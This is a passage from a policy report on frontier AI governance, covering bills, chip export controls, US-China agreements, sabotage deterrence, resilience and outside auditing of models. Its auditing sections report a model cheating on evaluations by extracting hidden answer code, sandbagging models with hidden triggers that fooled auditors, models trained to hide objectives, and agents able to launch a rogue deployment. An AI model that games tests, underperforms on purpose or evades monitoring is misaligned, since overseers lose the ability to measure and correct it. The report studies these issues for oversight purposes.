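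Bills that supporters describe as mandatory differ considerably in what they require. SB 53 requires companies to report information to the government. Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day for failing to comply, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). This goes much further than the current federal scheme, in which companies choose whether to submit models for cybersecurity testing. Yet King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the agency could not block the release or make the company fix anything.

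Some proposals would let the government stop a company. The FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft from September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government may still learn of many more incidents than it can act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the act, notes that companies would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, but that the government could intervene only in large events.

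### What market access can buy

A government can regulate a frontier developer based elsewhere by making compliance a condition of doing business in its territory. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the fines depend on worldwide turnover. New York will take the same approach within the United States. From January, a large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure and paid its share of the oversight costs, according to PolicyRisk.

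How much a government can demand of a developer depends on how much its market is worth to the company. If a country supplies 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue, the developer has reason to obey a rule that costs 0.1% of its worldwide revenue, but may leave if the rule costs 5%, perhaps because it delays a model everywhere. Governments can therefore use market access to obtain documents and tests more easily than restraint, and a large bloc like the EU can demand more than a single mid-sized country. Governments also have more leverage when several of them demand the same thing, because the company pays most of the cost of complying only once and would lose several markets by refusing.

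The leverage also depends on the company wanting to sell in Europe. The AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in California. The code's signatories promise to consider the risks of internal use, but a company that has not signed has made no such promise. A Chinese developer that releases open weights and has few European customers has little to lose from a European fine, and anyone in Europe could still download the model.

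The host government can also obstruct access. Britain had no legal right to the models that companies withheld from AISI in September at the White House's request, but a right might not have helped much. If Washington had issued a binding order to withhold them, a company subject to both countries' laws would have had to break one, and it has far more to lose at home. Control over market access therefore gives a state leverage over a reluctant company, but much less when the company's own government is reluctant too.

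### Why rival states might agree

Agreements between states are meant to deal with other governments directly. The usual objection is that each side gains by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) try to answer this objection on its own terms in *Against racing to AGI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI agents at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. People who favour racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that it matters greatly who controls it, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

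Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the resulting choice with illustrative payoffs. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint to a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and if it described AI correctly, holding back would not be worthwhile even for a side that fully trusted its rival to do the same.

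They argue that it leaves out many of the dangers of racing. A state that wins could still lose control of its AI. A rival that fears domination could attack it, or its own leaders could use the technology to seize power. Society could also break down under a series of rapid disruptions, or people could gradually hand over control because competition rewards it. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who rejects one still has to deal with the others. Racing makes the dangers worse because it leaves less time for safety research and for society to adapt. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination.

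Suppose the added danger cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Holding back is now the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, but below that threshold racing is still better. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the problem shifts from greed to a lack of trust, which governments can do something about. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against a rival who is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that a state can influence its rival through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

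The argument works only if governments believe in the dangers. A president who considers them a hoax would still go by the original numbers and race.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what an agreement might look like in practice. In its "Plan A" scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, explains the steps. The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through customer records and the high power use of large data centres. The group estimates that they would find 98.5% of these chips. Nearly all chips end up in data centres that both sides can inspect, with monitoring technology that still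 needs a year or two of development.

Under this plan, companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training and selling models under a shared capability limit, which the United States and China raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as able as the most gifted people, and spend roughly ten years using it to work out how to align anything stronger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes a stricter coalition, also led by the United States and China. It would halt dangerous advances in capability until development can go ahead safely, while people keep using today's safe applications.

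The essay gives two reasons why China might accept. China's leaders share some American worries about disruption and loss of control, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. The second reason is also a problem for the plan, because the United States would be giving up its lead. The scenario assumes that American leaders choose wisely while everyone else acts in their own interest.

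The plan also has to work quickly, because arms control agreements often break down. The essay mentions New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A hidden 1.5% of chips could also eventually produce a dangerous AI, though the group thinks this would take more than a decade. More efficient training will in time let people do with a few machines what now takes a giant data centre. The start date may be an even bigger problem, because the group forecasts AI that can replace human researchers in 2027, which leaves very little time to negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify compliance.

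Smaller arrangements could start sooner. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that developers and governments have concentrated on preventing disasters and neglected how they would respond together if prevention failed. Each company bears the cost of its own preparations, while the benefits go to everyone, so companies prepare too little. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for what they would do in particular events, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act as promised.

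Such a registry would be far weaker than a treaty, but Mengesha thinks coordination should be judged by whether it improves on the present, even if it guarantees nothing. The same reasoning supports agreements among a few willing companies or states. By talking before an emergency, they can learn how the others would react to one. They gain less if the leading developer stays out, because its plans are the ones the others most need to know. A partial agreement to slow down is also much harder to sustain than one to share information, because outsiders can use the time to catch up.

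### Cost, delay, China and expertise

Industry groups object most often to the cost of complying with many different laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, warned on December 1 that inconsistent state rules weigh most on small businesses and could drive some services out of states where compliance is difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). But his example was online age checks, where some laws require companies to verify ages and others restrict the data they need to do so. The objection is weaker against the frontier laws, because most of their duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue and New York moved its wording closer to California's.

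The objection that legislation is slow is harder to answer. By mid-September, 11 bills from a bipartisan House package on AI had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte, who co-wrote the package, called the process "frustratingly slow". Laws can also become outdated. A threshold of 10^26 operations may miss a dangerous model once developers learn to train more efficiently. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the reviewers can only recommend changes. A regulator with the power to write rules, like New York's new office, can respond faster. Slow lawmaking also helps safety in one way, because a law that took years to pass is harder to drop than a company's promise.

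Opponents of regulation also say that any restriction would give China an advantage. In The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner answers that the United States should work with China and other countries against bad actors. That helps only if China is willing. A better reply is that some restrictions would delay American companies much less than others. Filing a safety report takes a company little time, and testing for 21 days before release takes somewhat more. A suspension could delay it by months, though Chinese developers that learn from American models might not gain all of that time.

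The state may also lack the expertise to judge frontier models, so it could block a harmless release or approve a dangerous one. The House draft of June 2026 tried to address this partly through outside auditors. Large developers would have had to pay for licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have given CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years. Auditors who depend on the companies for income may go easy on them, and the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's watchdog check their independence every year. The lack of expertise is also partly a result of the state's lack of power, because officials can hardly become good at examining models that companies are free to keep from them.

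### Where the dependence goes

A legal duty makes a company's willingness to cooperate matter less. If a less cooperative American company overtook a more cooperative one, which is one of the shifts that worry people most, the new leader would have the same duties from the day it took the lead.

But a government has to pass the law, enforce it and share what it produces, and for most frontier developers that is the US government or an American state. SB 53, for example, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It lets California pass incident reports to federal and state officials but makes no provision for giving them to foreign safety institutes. Warner's bill would similarly give models to the National Security Agency and guarantee nothing to AISI. A strong American law could therefore leave a tester in London dependent on a government's cooperation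 instead of a company's.

That government has not been very predictable. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration responded erratically to new Anthropic and OpenAI models and judged them by opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The power to suspend development for safety reasons would pass to whoever holds office next. An official could use it too rarely, or use it to punish a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

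The dependence is less severe if several governments have their own powers. California, New York and the EU can each demand information from the same company, so a policy change in one does not end all oversight. This is a practical argument against broad federal pre-emption, which would leave a single American authority in charge of frontier developers. Trahan's approach would keep stricter state laws as a backup if federal enforcement weakened.

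An agreement like Plan A would bring Chinese developers under common rules, which no American or European law can do, but it would make safety depend on both the American and Chinese governments. Either could wreck the agreement by leaving. Other countries would share the benefits in exchange for following the rules, but *Introducing Plan A* describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Britain, which now relies on the goodwill of American companies and the American government, would also have to rely on the Chinese government.

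## The case for safeguards that need no developer's consent

Laws and treaties depend on the cooperation of legislatures and rival countries, so some people who worry about AI look for safeguards that would still work if the leading developer shared nothing and its government took its side. They propose restricting the chips that developers need, watching for large training runs from outside, threatening to sabotage the most dangerous projects, or preparing society for attacks that use AI. These measures don't need the developer's consent, but they usually need the consent of someone else, such as a chipmaker, a foreign government or a water company.

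### Controlling the chips

Frontier models need tens of thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The chips also need fast memory, which comes mostly from South Korean companies. A government with power over any of these steps can slow a developer down without the developer's consent.

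The United States has used this power against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) describes how Japan and the Netherlands have also limited exports of chipmaking technology. China's chip industry remains weak. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) identifies lithography machines and memory as hard bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, which makes the country's most powerful AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

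China has obtained many American chips anyway. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Chinese companies also legally rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, and smugglers brought in more. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that renting supplies about 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22%. If those estimates are right, nearly half of China's AI computing power comes through routes that American officials had left open or failed to police.

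They have now moved to close the legal route. Since November 19, suppliers have needed a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That limit is low, since 760 chips at typical efficiency would take around ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier law. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also cover chips already installed, and data centres with Chinese customers have until February to get a licence or drop those customers. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* predicts a large effect on Chinese AI if the Commerce Department enforces the rule, but calls enforcement doubtful. The rule also exempts commercial uses such as social media. This is a problem because Alibaba and ByteDance run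 commercial services alongside their AI research.

Congress may go further through the annual defence bill, known as the NDAA. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include three measures, none of which was law yet:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months.
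- The Match Act would have Washington negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking tools to China, then impose controls on foreign toolmakers directly.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or check that they are still where they should be.

One way to track a chip is to have it answer signals from a server at a known location. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's response time limits how far it can be from the server. The semiconductor industry's association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On November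 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips.

The Commerce Department could choose a weaker method. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of the bill would accept "periodic" inspections, which need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could move chips around beforehand. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose any requirement. Even a perfect tracker would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

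Some opponents think the controls will backfire. A former congressman, writing in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which restricted exports of American satellites and encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those figures don't measure how powerful the chips are, and Epoch AI's estimate suggests that Huawei is still far behind. A better test will be the next flagship model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has been training it on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. If the training succeeds, the controls will probably still slow China, but they will no longer determine whether it can train frontier models.

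Export controls improve safety mainly by delaying foreign developers that might cooperate less than today's leaders. They have no effect on an American company that buys its chips at home, so they would not help if Anthropic became less careful or a less careful American rival overtook it. They also do little to prevent misuse of existing models, since running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training one.

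### Spotting a training run from outside

An outsider can check whether someone is training a very large model by looking for the chips, the electricity or the building. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take 30,000 H100s about three months. It would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, and the largest runs need far more.

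Analysts can count chips from sales and trade records, but only roughly. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, and Epoch AI treats the gap as a likely sign of smuggling. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and company data to trace other chips through universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries. Such work can show that chips are being diverted without showing how many. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The difference between the low and high ends of that range is enough chips for more than 40 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each.

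Satellites can spot large data centres by their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. It is harder to tell what happens inside, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers might spread a training run across several sites or hide a data centre underground.

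Inspectors can learn much more if they can enter a site. American export officers often can, because foreign companies fear being put on a trade blacklist, but a company can still deceive them. In December 2025 an officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to an American indictment, the company had sent the real servers to China and showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The United States had only eight of these officers worldwide last year, though it expects to have 20 by the end of 2026.

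| Method | What it can reveal | Does it work against an unwilling party? |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and trade records | Roughly how many chips reached a country | Yes, but with a wide margin of error |
| Satellite images, heat and power use | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Yes for large sites, less so for scattered or buried ones |
| Location checks on chips | Whether a chip is in its approved country | Partly, since an owner could disconnect the chip |
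| On-site inspection | Which chips are there and perhaps what they are doing | Only under strong pressure |
| Espionage | Plans, code and test results | Yes, but spies can rarely publish their evidence |

Methods that work without a developer's consent are best at finding hardware, and somebody still has to act on what they find. They would probably miss a dangerous ability that came from a better training method on the same chips, and they cannot show whether a model is misaligned.

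### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A government that found a dangerous AI project abroad and could not stop it by agreement might try to sabotage it. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

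Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state has good reason to stop a rival's project when it gets close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They think the state also has the means to stop the project. The state's spies could read the developer's messages, and its hackers or recruited insiders could quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and would still leave it open to hackers and insiders. States that understand this should avoid the projects most likely to provoke an attack, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

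Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position and want governments to make it more stable. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, put large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them. The inspectors could be AI systems that report only whether a site is building a forbidden model, to protect the developer's other secrets, though the paper calls this idea speculative.

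Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would be credible. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. Claude already helps to build its successors, and it would be hard to say when that help became recursive self-improvement. The attacked country could also rebuild or retaliate. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that a state with poor visibility might miss the advance that mattered, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack needlessly.

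Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is closer to preventing a country from getting nuclear weapons than to retaliating for their use. The attacker disables the rival's AI project, so it does not have to survive a first strike or work out who launched one. They accept that red lines will be vague at first, but say vague threats can work. They point out that no rival has taken down the American power grid, although nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks AI that recursively improves itself might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years.

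Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, make the more awkward objection that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop. Giving up its project means losing it for certain, whereas the sabotage might fail. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to buy time, but buying time is much less than the stable standoff MAIM is meant to create.

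They also say that the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is only partly convincing, because MAIM requires states to leave their AI projects open to attack. The original paper also calls for developers to protect their models' weights from terrorists, so a company would have to keep them out while remaining vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, which is to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Their RAND colleague Mazarr also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

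MAIM needs capable intelligence agencies, leaders who take superintelligence seriously and rivals who understand the threats. Few states could carry it out, and allies could hardly use it on each other. If an American company stopped admitting British testers, for example, Britain would not sabotage its data centre in Texas. The threat also applies only to bids for dominance, so it would not deter criminals who use ordinary models or prevent accidents with AI that companies have already released.

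### Making society harder to hurt

Resilience is a way to prepare for the possibility that someone will build or obtain dangerous AI despite efforts to prevent it. RAND (2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already contrasted it with the more common approach of changing how companies develop and release dangerous capabilities.

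Someone who designs a biological weapon with an AI model's help still has to obtain the DNA, grow the organism and spread it. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences whichever model the customer used. Health agencies can test sewage for new diseases, and good ventilation and stocks of protective equipment limit how many people an outbreak harms. To protect against cyberattacks, a power company can fix software flaws before attackers find them, keep critical machines off the internet and train staff to run the plant by hand. These measures work equally well whether the threat comes from an open-weight Chinese model or an American company's secret one.

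Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it risky to rely on aligning every model or keeping the best ones out of the wrong hands. They also think AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change, however quickly the models improve. If so, there is time to prepare, though much less if the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right.

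It is hard to check whether resilience is the most neglected defence, partly because people use the word for so many things. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* drew on more than 50 experts, who could not agree on a definition. But there are signs of neglect. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that governments could improve resilience without restricting what AI companies release, yet have been reluctant to pay for it; politicians get little credit for preventing an outbreak.

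Hendrycks and his co-authors are less hopeful about defence. They think that attackers have a strong advantage both in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on infrastructure, and that governments must therefore also restrict access to the most dangerous models. In cybersecurity, much depends on how quickly defenders act. AI can help a water company find the flaws in its systems, but an attacker needs only one that the company missed, and the company still has to fix the ones it finds, perhaps on old equipment that it cannot easily switch off.

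Resilience would help most against the breakdown that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear a series of rapid disruptions could cause. It would help much less if a misaligned AI could outthink the people defending against it, or if a government used AI to seize power. Thousands of hospitals, utilities, laboratories and local authorities would have to do the work. They are slow to organise, but no single one can undo the effort by refusing to take part.

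### How much still rests on Washington

Chip controls depend on far fewer actors. A single administration can loosen them, and the current one has changed direction more than once. It dropped a worldwide licensing rule in May 2025, allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China later that year and then tightened the rules in November 2026. By mid-November it had not endorsed the three bills in Congress, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Nvidia has reason to resist controls that reduce its sales, yet tracking its chips would probably rely on its technology. The Netherlands also loses business under a policy designed largely to protect an American lead, since ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. A war over Taiwan could cut off everyone's supply of new chips, including that of cooperative developers.

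A common-cause failure, in engineering, is when several safeguards fail together because they all relied on the same condition. Export controls, CAISI's testing and Britain's access to American models all depend to some extent on the White House. Chip controls may therefore be a poor backup for safety testing, because an administration that loses interest in one may lose interest in both.

Even resilience partly depends on the developers. According to ITPro, $25 billion for resilience has been committed by the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes largely from its stake in OpenAI. Defenders want the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do, and OpenAI chooses which security customers may use GPT-6 Cyber. If the leading developer refused to help, a power company could still repair its software and keep its backups, but it might have to search for flaws with a weaker model than its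 attackers had.

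## What outsiders can learn without access to a model's internals

A developer's refusal to cooperate does less harm when outsiders can learn more from commercial products and open-weight models. People who think the important facts are in a developer's unreleased models and private records have more reason to care who leads, or to want a law that compels access.

### What each kind of access can show

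Some of the most useful things a tester can get are outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "outside-the-box" access for training data, source code, logs and company documents. A tester may get these without the weights, or vice versa.

| Access | What a tester can learn | What usually stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the public product | Whether customers can get harmful help from it | What it could do with its safeguards off |
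| A version without safeguards | Roughly how far its dangerous abilities go | Whether it performed below its real ability |
| Visible reasoning | Whether it failed, refused or cheated | Anything that influenced the answer but is missing from the text |
| Internal activity | Whether signs of deception accompany an innocent answer | What those signs mean |
| Weights, with the right to retrain | Whether a little training brings out a hidden ability | Whether the ability was hidden or new |
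| Training data and records | Where a behaviour may have come from | How the model will behave in new situations |
| Staff interviews and incident reports | How the company uses and monitors the model | Whatever staff do not know or will not say |

Even generous access may not settle how capable a model is. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol with and without guardrails, and to its raw reasoning. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure, and relied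 partly on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Visible reasoning can be ambiguous too. Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Outsiders cannot tell from its text whether the newer model is worse at recognising tests or recognises them just as well without writing this down.

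METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model's misbehaviour. METR said it could worry more about a future model that seemed better behaved, because training might have taught that model to evade monitoring. It thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because checking requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

Outsiders face a similar limit after something goes wrong. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a business using another company's model may have its own logs, instructions to the model and records of what its AI agents did, which let it reconstruct part of an incident. A regulator who arrives afterwards typically has only inputs and outputs, and needs help from whoever holds the model to investigate further.

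### Experiments with planted secrets

Researchers can compare kinds of access by running an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a secret and another group tries to find it. The organisers know the secret, so they can score auditors who have different kinds of access. Nobody can score audits this way when it is unclear whether the model has a secret.

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

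This suggests that deeper access helps, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The game also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the weights and how much from the training data. A team could succeed without any interpretability work by searching the training data for the origins of a suspicious behaviour, a method that *AI Deception* (2025) lists separately from studying a model's internals.

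AISI ran a harder game with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI on sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Oak's trigger was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of four. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion.

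The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Cedar had fooled them because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked honest. The probes gave better evidence, but they also reacted to the double negatives, and the auditors did not rely on them.

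The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models. Their confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%, although they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to retrain Oak on the test where it was underperforming. Later analysis showed that training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored either sandbagger's full performance. The same training sometimes also improved harmless models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Retraining may therefore be enough for a tester who only wants to know what a model can do, but it requires the developer's permission.

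*AuditBench*, by contrast, found that questioning models worked better than examining their internals. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a slight bias towards Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each attempt. Using ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The rate rose to 58% with the best tool, which had another AI write many openings for the model to continue as plain text.

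White-box tools helped less. On models with weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference when it had learned from example conversations. On models with stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they did not have.

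Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also got their best results from black-box methods. They trained models to know something, such as the user's gender, and deny knowing it. One of the most effective techniques was to write the start of the model's answer ("My secret is:") and let the model continue. White-box methods helped consistently, but were less effective.

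These results probably differ largely because the auditors were looking for different things. A model that flatters people will eventually flatter an auditor, but a sandbagging model can give exactly the answers a weaker model would give, so its outputs may contain no clue. If this is right, questioning works better for finding what a model tends to do than for finding abilities it doesn't show, and testers looking for dangerous abilities need to know about those hidden abilities.

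*AuditBench* may also understate the value of white-box tools. Its investigator agent was a small model that often failed to use good evidence. In one case, a tool found internal patterns related to programming tests, which pointed to the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about code. Today's much stronger agents might do better.

An ordinary customer might not have been able to get the same good black-box results. Some of these tools require the tester to write part of the model's reply, send it text outside the usual chat format or make it write the user's side of a conversation. Cywiński and colleagues count all of this as black-box access but note that some of it goes beyond what standard services offer. A developer that wanted to limit what outsiders could find could switch these options off without hiding anything normally considered part of the model's internals.

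### Who received access, and on what terms

Few outsiders have much access beyond the public product. University researchers who want to examine a model's internals can use open-weight models or work with company staff. *AuditBench* and the study of secret knowledge both used open-weight models and had co-authors from Anthropic.

METR had unusually deep access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to stop. An outsider with only the public models could have studied what the agents could do, but would have had to guess how closely the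 companies monitored them.

METR itself described weaknesses in the terms for that report. Any company could have left the project without the public knowing. METR also wanted to keep good working relations, so it set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not consider central. A commenter on the report observed that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts free use of the models.

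METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can withhold even from a report it has invited. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

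Anthropic's newest arrangement goes further by giving six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on.

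| Evaluator and subject | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, DeepSeek and Qwen models, 2025 | Testing without the developers' involvement | None |
| METR, four developers, February–March 2026 | Best internal models, raw reasoning, private information | Could redact private information or withdraw silently, but not veto the report |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Versions with and without guardrails, raw reasoning, answers to questions | OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on private information |
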